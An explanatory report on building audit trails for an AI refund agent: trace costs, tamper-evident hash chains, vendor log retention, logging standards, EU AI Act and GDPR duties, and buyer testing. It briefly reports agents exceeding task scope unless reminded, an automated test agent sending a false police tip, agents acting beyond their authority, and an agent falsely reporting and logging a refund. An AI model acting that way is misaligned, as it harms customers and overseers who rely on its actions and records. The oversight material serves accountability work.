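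Paying the bill also leaves other questions open. The retailer may want to recover the money from the supplier of the warehouse system, and it will want to prevent a repeat. If a manager is thinking of disciplining clerk 12 over the laptop, the retailer's liability is no evidence against the clerk, because the retailer has to pay either way.

### Cheap to store, expensive to read

Storing complete traces costs very little because they are text. The retail runs in AgentRx average about 37 steps of 480 characters, or about 18,000 characters per run. Ten thousand runs would take up about 180 megabytes. Even if the software saved the whole growing prompt again at every step, the total would be only a few gigabytes. Recording also hardly slows the agent down. Nian and colleagues measured a typical delay of about eight milliseconds.

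The main demand is on people's time. Diagnosing 10,000 runs at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years' work for one person. Diagnosing only the 50 unauthorised refunds would take about 17 hours, plus the time needed to find them.

Software is much cheaper. Barke and colleagues' plain AI judge cost $0.05 per run, and a cheaper variant of AgentRx cost $0.18, so 10,000 runs would cost $500 or $1,800. Those tools start from runs already known to have failed, so a retailer can't assume they will pick out the bad refunds. The larger objection to keeping everything is that the traces are full of customers' personal details, which the retailer then has to protect.

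### Full traces without the authority

A trace that includes every step can still leave out what an accountable organisation needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which parts of an accountable process each one made clear.

| Part of the process | Documents that made it clear |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
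| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

These counts don't measure how often agents fail in use. One person coded the documents, which cover only what their writers chose to publish. Many other documents covered these subjects in part, including 38 that touched on repair. There is also little reason for a research paper to describe an appeals process for a mock shop where nobody's money is at stake.

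The paper's more useful point is that a technically complete trace can still be inadequate for accountability. A list of tool calls may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised that recipient, which policy allowed the message or who can retract it. Shi and DiFranzo say that keeping more data won't solve this, because developers design traces for debugging and can fix a bug without knowing any of those things.

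The trace of the laptop refund has the same weakness. It shows that clerk 12 approved £400 before the agent paid, which satisfies the £200 rule, but not whether clerk 12 was allowed to approve that much. If clerks can approve refunds up to £300 and only managers can go higher, the refund broke a rule even though every step is in the trace. The trace also doesn't show who could have recalled the payment.

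The retailer should handle these two gaps differently. Approval limits change, perhaps the week before a disputed refund, so the software should save the clerk's limit with each approval. The shop's organisation determines who can recall a payment, so the retailer can write that down once in a procedure. The trace then needs only a payment reference so staff can find the right payment quickly.

The people affected usually can't see the trace. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that they may need only four things: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. The Philadelphia police had the action in their own records. One line in the form to explain that the message came from an automated Anthropic test would have helped them more than any extra detail in Anthropic's logs.

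### Every run, but not every detail

The retailer can't predict which refund a customer will dispute or which step will have caused the problem, so it has good reason to record every refund request, paid or refused, and every step in which the agent receives information or changes something. This uncertainty isn't a reason to record every detail of those steps, because the retailer can predict most of the kinds of facts a dispute will involve, such as amounts, approvals and limits.

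So the argument supports only the more modest conclusion that an organisation should record the fields that accountability requires. A record of every action isn't enough if it leaves out authority, and it can include a lot that nobody needs.

The retailer should still keep the full text that the model received, in its original order. In the police case, the verdict depended on the exact wording of an instruction. The order matters too. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the scope of its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A field that recorded only "reminder given" would be the same in both cases.

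## Who holds the trace and whether it can be trusted

If the retailer blames the vendor for the laptop refund and wants its £400 back, it has to rely on a trace that the vendor's software wrote and the vendor's servers store. The vendor could have changed that trace. If the retailer stored it instead, the vendor could object that the retailer might have changed it. The trace's value as evidence depends on which program made each record and whether anyone could have altered it later undetected.

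### Four places to make a record

| Where | What it holds on the laptop | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | "A clerk approved the refund, so I paid it" | Anything the model gets wrong or leaves out |
| The harness | The full prompt, each tool request and each result | What happened inside other companies' systems |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The call to refund £400, its result, and whether the gateway allowed it | The prompt, and any call that doesn't pass through the gateway |
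| The payment system | £400 to the customer's card, the time and the login used | The customer's message and the shop's instructions |

The model's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did, because an agent that can tell a customer about a refund that never happened can also record that refund in a log.

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends recording the trail in the harness, because the harness handles every prompt before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. The guide warns that the system under investigation is then writing its own trail. If someone has planted false material in what the agent reads, the agent's records may be false too. To reduce this risk, the guide recommends letting the harness add entries to the store but not read, change or delete them, and keeping the store where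 the agent's tools can't reach it.

That protects the trace from the agent, but not from the vendor if the vendor runs the harness and owns the trace storage. A gateway is useful because the retailer can run one itself. It will record the exact amount the agent asked to refund, but not why the agent asked.

The payment company's record is the best evidence that the money moved, and neither the retailer nor the vendor controls it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, similarly recommends combining the agent's own logs with CloudTrail, a service through which AWS itself records calls to its systems. Such records identify an agent only if it has its own login. If the refund agent uses clerk 12's login, the payment company's record will show that clerk 12 made the payment for the laptop.

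The retailer should therefore keep records from at least two places that different companies control. If the harness's record and the payment company's record both show £400 at 14:05:42, one party alone could hardly have invented the transaction.

### A chain of three records

Agreement between two records supports only the facts that both contain. The clerk's approval may appear only in the harness's log, so the retailer needs a way to detect changes to that log.

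Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a simple one and built a small program that uses it. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Their program uses a standard method called SHA-256 and calculates

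*hash of this record = SHA-256(this record + hash of the previous record)*

The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three records from the laptop refund, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| | Previous hash | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | GENESIS | 14:02:20, warehouse reports "Returned on Monday" | 7c1e |
| Record 2 | 7c1e | 14:05:40, clerk 12 approves £400 on order 5120 | b93a |
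| Record 3 | b93a | 14:05:42, agent refunds £400 | 20d5 |

Suppose someone later changes "clerk 12" to "clerk 15" in record 2.

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of record 2 and gets 4f08. The log has b93a, so the auditor knows that something has changed.
2. If the person also replaced b93a with 4f08, record 2 now looks fine. But record 3 still gives the previous hash as b93a, so the link between them is broken.
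3. To mend the link, the person has to change record 3, which changes its hash as well. The same goes for every later record.

Without an outside check, replaying the chain cannot confirm that nobody has altered the log or cut it short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. If record 3 is deleted from the end of the log, records 1 and 2 still match each other, and someone who controls the whole file can change a record and recalculate every hash. The chain becomes much more useful once a second party holds a copy of the latest hash. For instance, if the vendor sent that hash to the retailer every evening, it could not later rewrite that day's records without causing a mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an outside service for stronger protection.

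A digital signature also shows who sealed the record. The vendor signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A clerk or an intruder who edits the log without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for the new hashes, and the vendor can't easily deny later that the log is its own. But the vendor has the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again.

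*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a design that assumes the log's keeper might be dishonest from the start. Older designs assumed that the keeper was honest until a break-in, so they protected only the records made before it. In the new design, the keeper signs and publishes a summary of the entire log each time it adds an event. Outside auditors collect these summaries and demand proof that each new one still covers everything in the old ones.

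Crosby and Wallach also reduced the amount of data needed to check a log. With an ordinary chain, an auditor might need 800 megabytes to confirm that one event is in a log of 80 million. They arranged the hashes in a tree, by hashing the events, then pairs of those hashes, then pairs of the results, until a single hash was left at the top. To check one event, the auditor needs only the roughly 27 hashes beside its path to the top, and the proof took 3 kilobytes. A shop with a thousand refunds a month doesn't need the tree, because a computer can recheck its entire chain almost instantly.

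But "tamper-evidence requires auditing", in the paper's words, so a log that nobody examines gives no protection, however good its mathematics.

### What an intact chain leaves open

Record 1 above contains the warehouse system's false report, which the program sealed without altering it. Every hash and signature will pass verification, but these checks show only that the entry hasn't changed since the program wrote it. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source can put garbage into their log.

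A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the harness has no field for approvals, record 3 links directly to record 1 and the chain shows no break. Numbering the records doesn't help, since the missing event never got a number. The retailer still needs an outside list of refunds, such as the card company's, to find any that are missing.

If the log holds only a hash of the prompt, the retailer can confirm that a saved prompt is the one the model received, but nobody can recover the prompt from the hash. Ojewale and colleagues' program records hashes of requests and responses to protect privacy, with an optional short preview. Someone then has to keep the full text elsewhere, under tighter access, for as long as a dispute might arise.

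Even a good log has these limits, and many agents don't have one. Of the research approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed for *Auditable Agents*, only two included any protection against unnoticed changes.

### Tests of delay and of missing logs

Such protection needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured a small delay when they tested Aegis, a program that sits between the model's request for a tool and the tool itself. Aegis checks the details of each call against the organisation's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed and chained record of what it did.

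Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds in one call in 20 and 23.1 milliseconds in one in 100. A refund with five tool calls would take about 0.04 seconds longer, which no customer would notice because the model itself typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Waiting for a clerk's approval could add a noticeable delay.

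Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks the researchers selected, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If that rate carried over to a retailer whose agent makes 3,000 harmless calls a month, Aegis would interrupt 36 of them. Dealing with those interruptions could easily cost the retailer more than the delay does.

The researchers also tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. Their method slightly adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key and differs for each agent. Someone with the right records can later use the text, without the logs, to work out which agent wrote each part. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. On a separate measure, with every agent's name removed, it got 21.5% to 24.5% right, compared with 0% to 4.2%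 for the other methods tested.

So recovery is possible but poor, and its uses are narrow. It could help show which of several agents wrote a misleading email to a customer, but it can't show whether a clerk approved £400 or repair an altered log. Someone also has to build the pattern into the agents beforehand, which a buyer that rents a model from another company usually can't do.

Nian and colleagues tested their own tools in all of these experiments, and they say independent replication would strengthen the case. The delay is the easiest result to believe, because checking and hashing a short record takes little computation. The 48 blocked attacks are weaker evidence, since the team chose the attacks. The researchers also didn't take any single real system through a whole audit, from the live run to a verdict.

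### What a buyer may not be able to get

Customers usually cannot read the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's documentation states that the reasoning text customers see is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". The company returns the full version encrypted, so that the customer can send it back for the model to continue from. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same arrangement for customers who use Claude through Amazon.

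On several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only the account that created this encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for others to train models on them. But if an outside auditor reruns a saved conversation from a separate account, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning and continues without an error message, so the auditor could easily think the rerun started from the same point as the original.

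Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted, so a retailer without access to it loses less than it might seem. Darinor suggests saving the inputs to the decision instead: the prompt and the tool descriptions. The retailer or its vendor can do that without the AI lab's help.

Short retention is a more serious problem. Anthropic's standard retention period for business customers is 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Once a session on a user's own machine has passed its retention period, a request for it returns "not found", according to Anthropic's *Retrieve a local session*. Darinor gives the same 30-day default for OpenAI's developer interface. The retailer's finance team noticed the missing laptop after a month, by which time the AI lab's copy might already have been deleted. AWS suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years. The law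 may set its own periods, but for a dispute like this one the retailer needs a copy whose retention period it controls.

Some products have also left whole kinds of activity out of the official record. Anthropic's Compliance API lets companies retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. In March 2026 Anthropic warned that this service, its audit logs and its data exports did not capture work in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed audit trails. In August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced trial coverage of most ways of using both products, but not of sessions that run through other companies' clouds. By November the service covered several more products. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* says that the company's compliance service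 includes new meeting transcripts but not old meetings that a customer imports.

Coverage can change within months, so a buyer should check the documentation for its exact product and plan, and check again after updates. It should also check that recording is on. According to Anthropic's training material, the company captures some records only while the Compliance API is active, and nobody can add the missing ones later. Anthropic's separate feed of technical data from Cowork sends nothing by default.

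Even the record of a session that the service covers may lack what an investigator needs. According to Anthropic's technical reference, transcripts of sessions on users' machines omit the standing instructions and include only a marker that there were some. Anyone investigating something like the false police tip would have to find the version of the instructions that applied to that session somewhere else.

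The refund agent raises another difficulty because the retailer is the vendor's customer, not the AI lab's. Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the content of conversations only to organisations on its Enterprise plan. A vendor that uses the model through a developer account can retrieve only a list of account activity, so it has to save the conversations itself. The retailer can see them only if its contract with the vendor gives it access.

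The full record of what happened with the laptop is therefore split between several companies. The vendor has the prompts, the warehouse supplier has the false report of a return, and the card company has the payment. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict, when each party holds only part of a trace, as an unsolved problem. Tracing an agent's output gets harder when staff copy it into an email or a support ticket, because the copy usually loses the details of the run that produced it.

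Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial solution for companies that don't want to share their logs. Each company publishes a signed reference to a record, with the record's hash and a few harmless details. The vendor could give the retailer such a reference for every refund. In a dispute, the vendor would have to produce a prompt that matched the hash, which would keep it from substituting another one. This works only if the vendor still has the prompt, so the contract should also state how long the vendor will keep prompts.

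### Formats that companies can share

Putting the parts of a trace together is much easier if every company labels its records the same way. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are the main attempt to standardize these labels.

The names in these conventions have kept changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to a separate project. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this project had made no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software not to switch to newer names by default. This avoids breaking customers' systems, but it means two products can both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same thing. Darinor considers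 the fields for a single model call settled enough to use. It is more cautious about those for sessions, agents' identities and hand-offs between agents, the fields an investigator of a shared run would need most.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The software engineer Kapil Duraphe criticised the protocol in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a September 2026 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He credits the latest release with giving companies better control over which agents can reach which systems. But he says the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a company may not be able to find out afterwards what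 an agent did and who authorised it.

The criticism is mostly fair, though the July release included one useful step. Suppose the harness gives the laptop refund a tracking number and sends it with each tool call. If the payment server writes the same number in its own log, anyone with both logs can match the entries. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists agreed names for the fields that carry this number, so software from different companies can recognise it. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change covers only how to label the number. It doesn't require anyone to send one or specify what the payment server should record.

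In the same release, the maintainers began to retire the protocol's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry. There's a sensible case for this, because a standard for connecting tools doesn't also have to define audit records, and two competing log formats would be worse than one. But OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI aren't finished.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers had named audit trails earlier in 2026 as a problem that companies kept running into. They expected to handle most such problems through optional extensions, to avoid making the basic protocol heavier for everyone. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November 2026 sets the next release for 30 March 2027. It lists no work on audit trails or tracing, although it allows for unlisted additions. It does include work on agents' identities and on how a person delegates authority to an agent, which would help with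 Duraphe's question about who authorised an action.

The retailer can now choose its own tracking number for each refund request and ask the vendor, the warehouse supplier and the payment company to store it with their records. It should also have the vendor record the log format's version in every entry, because a field name that changed in 2026 may be hard to interpret in a dispute two years later.

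## Legal duties to keep logs and the limits set by privacy

Suppose the retailer opens a branch in Ireland, so that EU law applies to it. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and handling refunds isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act doesn't require the retailer to log what its refund agent does. EU data protection law does cover the agent's traces, because they contain customers' names, messages and payments. That law limits what the retailer may keep and for how long.

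### Three articles on logs

The retailer would have logging duties if it bought an agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, since hiring is on the high-risk list. Three articles divide the work:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
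| 26 | Buyer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period, and monitor the system |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text with its amended dates, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the vendor monitor the system after the sale
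- helping the buyer monitor how the system operates

This wording doesn't require a full trace. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act sets no log format and, for most systems, no specific fields. But a log of final scores alone probably wouldn't be enough. If the hiring agent rejected applicants because it couldn't open their CVs, nobody could identify that risk without a record of the failed attempts.

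The law sets a fixed list of what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, which these logs miss. The retailer's missing approval shows why these things are worth recording, but it is less certain that Article 12 requires it. Lawmakers explicitly required logs to identify the human reviewer only for biometric systems, which suggests that they didn't mean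 this as a minimum for every system. However, Article 26 requires buyers to assign competent people to oversee the system, and a buyer will find it hard to show that it did so without a record of those people's decisions.

The duty is also limited to logs "under their control", so the retailer may have nothing it must keep if the hiring agent's logs exist only on the vendor's servers. If an AI lab holds the only copy of the prompts and deletes it after 30 days, the vendor could likewise argue that it never controlled that copy.

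Six months can also be too short. An applicant whom the agent rejected in January might not learn until August that it had rejected most applicants over 50. But the retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, so a vendor of hiring software would have trouble defending a decision to keep logs for only six months if complaints often arrive later than that.

### Later dates and older systems

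None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, many agents will fall outside them:

- Agents for uses that aren't high-risk have no logging duties under these articles. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that this includes some systems in sensitive areas such as employment.
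- An agent inside a regulated product doesn't count as a safety component if it only assists users or makes a service more efficient. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, adds that it does count if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.
- Systems already on the market on the starting date stay outside until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

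The exemption for older systems is poorly suited to agents. A vendor could start selling its hiring agent in November 2027 and have no logging duties until it made a significant change to the agent. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and the amended article leaves open whether that counts as a significant change. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing whether it thinks its product is exempt.

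The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. The Office supervises systems whose vendor also made the underlying model. Companies under its supervision therefore need a way to pause automatic deletion.

### The unfinished standard

Technical standards are supposed to set out how vendors can meet Article 12. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because these standards were late.

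In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. The draft ties its general requirements to levels of traceability and includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log. It also covers storage, protection of the logs and privacy. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the draft is the European counterpart of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which supplies much of the technical foundation. The international standard had reached its final draft by June, but neither standard was finished.

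The European draft still has several steps to go:

1. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it.
2. If the outcome is positive, the standards bodies can publish it without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call this an exceptional measure to save time, and say they will deal with the comments in the next version.
3. The Commission reviews the published standard. If it accurately reflects the law, the Commission has the EU's Official Journal list it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
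4. Vendors that follow the listed standard then get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

Skipping the vote gets a standard to vendors sooner, but faults already reported may stay in it until the next version. A vendor that waits for the finished text could still have very little time to change its software. CEN and CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) listed 14 June 2027 as the international standard's European publication date, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

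### Older rules for US brokers

Brokers in the United States have long had much more specific duties. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to record each customer order, including its terms, the account, the time the broker received it, the price and the person who entered it. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep these records and their business communications for at least three years. Under changes that took effect in 2023, a broker can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail of every change and deletion so that it can recreate the original record.

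These rules make it much easier to tell whether a record is complete. An inspector can see that an order record lacks a price, whereas under Article 12 the inspector would first have to argue that the price was relevant to one of the three purposes. But fixed fields become outdated. Rule 17a-3 has fields for the person who entered an order and for orders that customers enter electronically themselves, and an AI agent that places orders on the broker's behalf fits neither well.

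FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond their intended authority, and that long chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and described storing logs of prompts and outputs along with the model version. The report created no new duties. A broker must record the price of a trade, but whether it must also keep the prompt that led an agent to make the trade depends on how regulators interpret rules that predate such agents.

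### Singapore's voluntary approach

IMDA's voluntary framework for agents advises organisations to decide what they want monitoring to achieve before they choose what to log, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and changes to database records. Unlike the AI Act's logging articles, this advice covers a refund agent.

IMDA also helped steer the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Auditability and traceable identity are two of its ten principles. A refund agent with its own login would meet part of the traceable identity principle.

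A retailer can follow this guidance now, without waiting for 2027, and adapt it to the size of its payments, but the law doesn't require it to. Bengio and colleagues write that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for AI developers. A small shop may be more motivated by the risk of losing a £400 dispute than by any framework.

### What data protection law limits

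The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Four of its rules affect traces directly:

- Data minimisation: a company may process only the personal data that it needs for its purpose.
- Purpose limitation: it must specify that purpose when it collects the data, and generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible one.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires.
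- Erasure: people can ask a company to delete their data, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records and the needs of legal claims.

The purpose of recording every step of a run must be specific, such as settling disputes about refunds, and not just that the record might be useful one day. Any step could turn out to matter in a dispute, so minimisation is a stronger argument against keeping a whole trace for years than against recording it in the first place. It hardly affects technical fields such as the agent's version number, which normally reveal nothing about a person.

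If the customer who got the laptop refund asks the retailer two months later to delete their data, the retailer can keep the records it needs to recover the £400. It would have a weaker case for keeping the whole conversation about refunding a cracked kettle once nobody could realistically dispute that refund, although it may need the payment record for its accounts.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum for keeping the hiring agent's logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR, in turn, lets a company refuse to delete data that the law requires it to keep. The retailer can probably refuse a rejected applicant who asks for deletion in the second month, but it should expect a dispute.

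Traces also record what staff do. A trace showing that clerk 12 approves most refunds in eight seconds gives the retailer information about its safeguard, but it is also a record of how fast that clerk works. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The refund agent isn't high-risk, but the GDPR still requires the retailer to tell clerks what it records about them and why.

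Passwords and access keys can end up in a trace too, because an agent uses them to reach other systems and customers sometimes paste them into messages. If a trace store held working keys to the payment service, anyone who broke into it could send money. In 2024 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €91 million after it stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems.

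### One refund trace, field by field

Suppose the customer with the laptop wrote that she was returning it late because she had been in hospital, and gave her phone number. Suppose also that the software would record the payment service's access key with each refund unless someone stopped it. The retailer could treat the trace like this:

| Part of the trace | Treatment | Audit question it gives up |
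|---|---|---|
| Access key | Never record it, only a label for the key | None that an auditor should need |
| Card number | Mask all but the last four digits | Whether two refunds with the same four digits went to the same card |
| Phone number | Mask it | Whether several accounts share a number, which can be a sign of fraud |
| Account 881 | Replace it with a keyed hash | Who the customer was, for anyone without the key |
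| Message and full prompt | Restrict them to staff who handle disputes, and delete them after 12 months if there is no dispute | After deletion, whether the excuse was good enough or the message hid an instruction |
| Clerk 12 | Show most readers only the clerk's role and approval limit | For those readers, whether one clerk approves unusually many bad refunds |
| Model's written reasoning, if available | Delete it after 30 days | What the model wrote about its decision, which is unreliable evidence anyway |
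| Amount, order number, times, approval and versions | Keep them for as long as accounts and claims require | None while the retailer keeps them |

After all this, the finance team can still check the £200 rule, which needs almost none of the sensitive material.

An ordinary hash would do little to hide the account number. If account numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, and a computer can hash them all in minutes and look for the match. A keyed hash mixes a secret into the calculation, so an outsider without the secret can't work out who the customer was, but the retailer can still see that the same customer made six requests. The retailer has to store the secret away from the traces. Because the retailer can link the hash back to the customer, the GDPR still treats the hash as personal data in the retailer's hands.

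The retailer can delete a message early without breaking the hash chain if the chain holds only the message's hash and the retailer stores the text separately. A short message such as "Where is my refund?" is easy to guess from its hash, so the software should add a random string to the message before hashing it and delete that string along with the message.

The hospital stay is harder to handle because health data get extra protection under the GDPR, so a privacy officer would want to mask it first. But if the shop accepts late returns "with a good excuse", the stay is also the main evidence that the agent applied the policy correctly. A label such as "medical reason given" would protect the customer better, but an auditor would then have to trust whoever chose the label. For this field, the retailer should keep the original sentence for a limited time and let very few people read it.

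### Surveillance and record design

Critics of full traces worry about their effects on the workplace as well as about leaks. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and lead staff to resist. Clerks who know that the software times every approval may wait a minute before clicking, without reading any more of the order.

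For years, managers at the clothing chain H&M's service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' illnesses, holidays and family problems, and used them in decisions about their jobs. Staff found out in 2019, when a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for a few hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million. Software that saves every conversation can collect similar details without anyone deciding to record them.

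The opposing view is that good record design prevents most of this harm. Shi and DiFranzo propose different views of the same trace for different readers, linked by one identifier for the action. A developer could see the tool errors, an auditor the permissions and approvals, and the customer the decision and how to challenge it. They accept that a full trace can expose sensitive data but warn that a summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. With linked views, the retailer can keep that evidence without showing it to everyone.

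Deletion schedules help at least as much. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a month would hold 72,000 conversations if it kept them all for six years. If customers disputed 2% and it deleted the rest after 12 months, it would hold about 13,200, or 82% fewer. But it couldn't properly investigate a complaint that its agent had treated people with foreign names unfairly two years ago, because it would need both the names and the conversations, and most of those conversations would be gone.

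Log design protects well against accidental exposure and idle curiosity, but less well against the organisation itself. A retailer that holds the key can identify customer 881 whenever it likes, and a manager can ask for clerk 12's approval times. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because news publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under that order ended in September 2025.

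On balance, the design view is right for the refund agent, because its most useful audit fields are also its least private. The view is less convincing for an agent that handles medical complaints or staff grievances, where the case may consist entirely of private details. For the clerks, the retailer needs a rule as well as a design. It could agree with them in writing to use approval times to check whether the review step works, but not to set individual targets. It should also log who opens a restricted trace and why, so the clerks' representatives can check whether managers have kept to the agreement.

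## How a buyer combines vendor results with its own tests and traces

The retailer has the vendor's results on 10,000 cases, the conditions attached to them, and software that can trace every refund request. It could use them in this order:

1. Write down which outcomes matter in its own shop.
2. Keep the vendor's results wherever their conditions hold.
3. Test the rest on its own cases.
4. Try the agent on a limited number of real requests, with clerks making the payments.
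5. Keep checking after that, and test again when the agent or the shop changes.

### Deciding what to measure

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) calls the first step context specification. It means turning people's loose worries about an AI system in one workplace into named things to observe and measure there. A team talks to the people who chose the system, those who will use it and those it affects. The team then writes a Context Brief, which sets out who is involved, where decisions are made, how the system could lead to good or bad outcomes, and what is still unknown.

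In the example, an invented rail operator wants an AI tool to rank applicants for control-room jobs. The vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlists. The brief lists the risk that recruiters short of time will accept the top names by default, while the ranking may overlook skill in handling disruption. Testing the ranking alone couldn't show how recruiters use it. Someone also has to find out whether the software records when recruiters overrule the tool, and then count how often they do.

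Holmes and colleagues therefore separate questions that a test on a computer can answer from those that require watching people at work. The retailer's brief might include these:

| Worry | What to measure | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives money away | Unauthorised refunds as a share of all requests | Vendor's results and a local test |
| Honest customers get nothing | Share of valid requests that the agent refuses | Local test, then the pilot |
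| Clerks approve without looking | Share of deliberately planted bad refunds that clerks catch | Pilot |
| Nobody can answer a complaint | Share of sampled refunds that staff can explain from the trace | Pilot |

Holmes and colleagues haven't tried the method in a real organisation, and they acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills and documents it needs. A shop can probably do without most of the method. A clerk, someone from finance and someone who handles complaints could write a usable brief in an afternoon.

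The retailer should also state in the brief what result would be good enough. Singapore AISI suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the agent does otherwise, such as sending money to a stranger's card. For everything else it suggests a comparison, such as with the clerks' own rate of unauthorised refunds. The retailer should settle the list and the comparison before it sees any results.

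### What testers in Singapore found

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by the regulator IMDA, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the firms tested applications including an airport's chatbot and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. Only three of the 17 applications used agents.

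Testers used general benchmarks in five of the 17 cases, and only for risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic content or insecure code. Most of the organisations cared about accuracy, but testers needed examples specific to the application to check whether answers drawn from an organisation's own documents were accurate and complete. In 13 of the 17 cases, they had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. The retailer is better off because it has years of refund requests, but someone still has to mark the correct decision for each one, since clerks' past decisions weren't always right.

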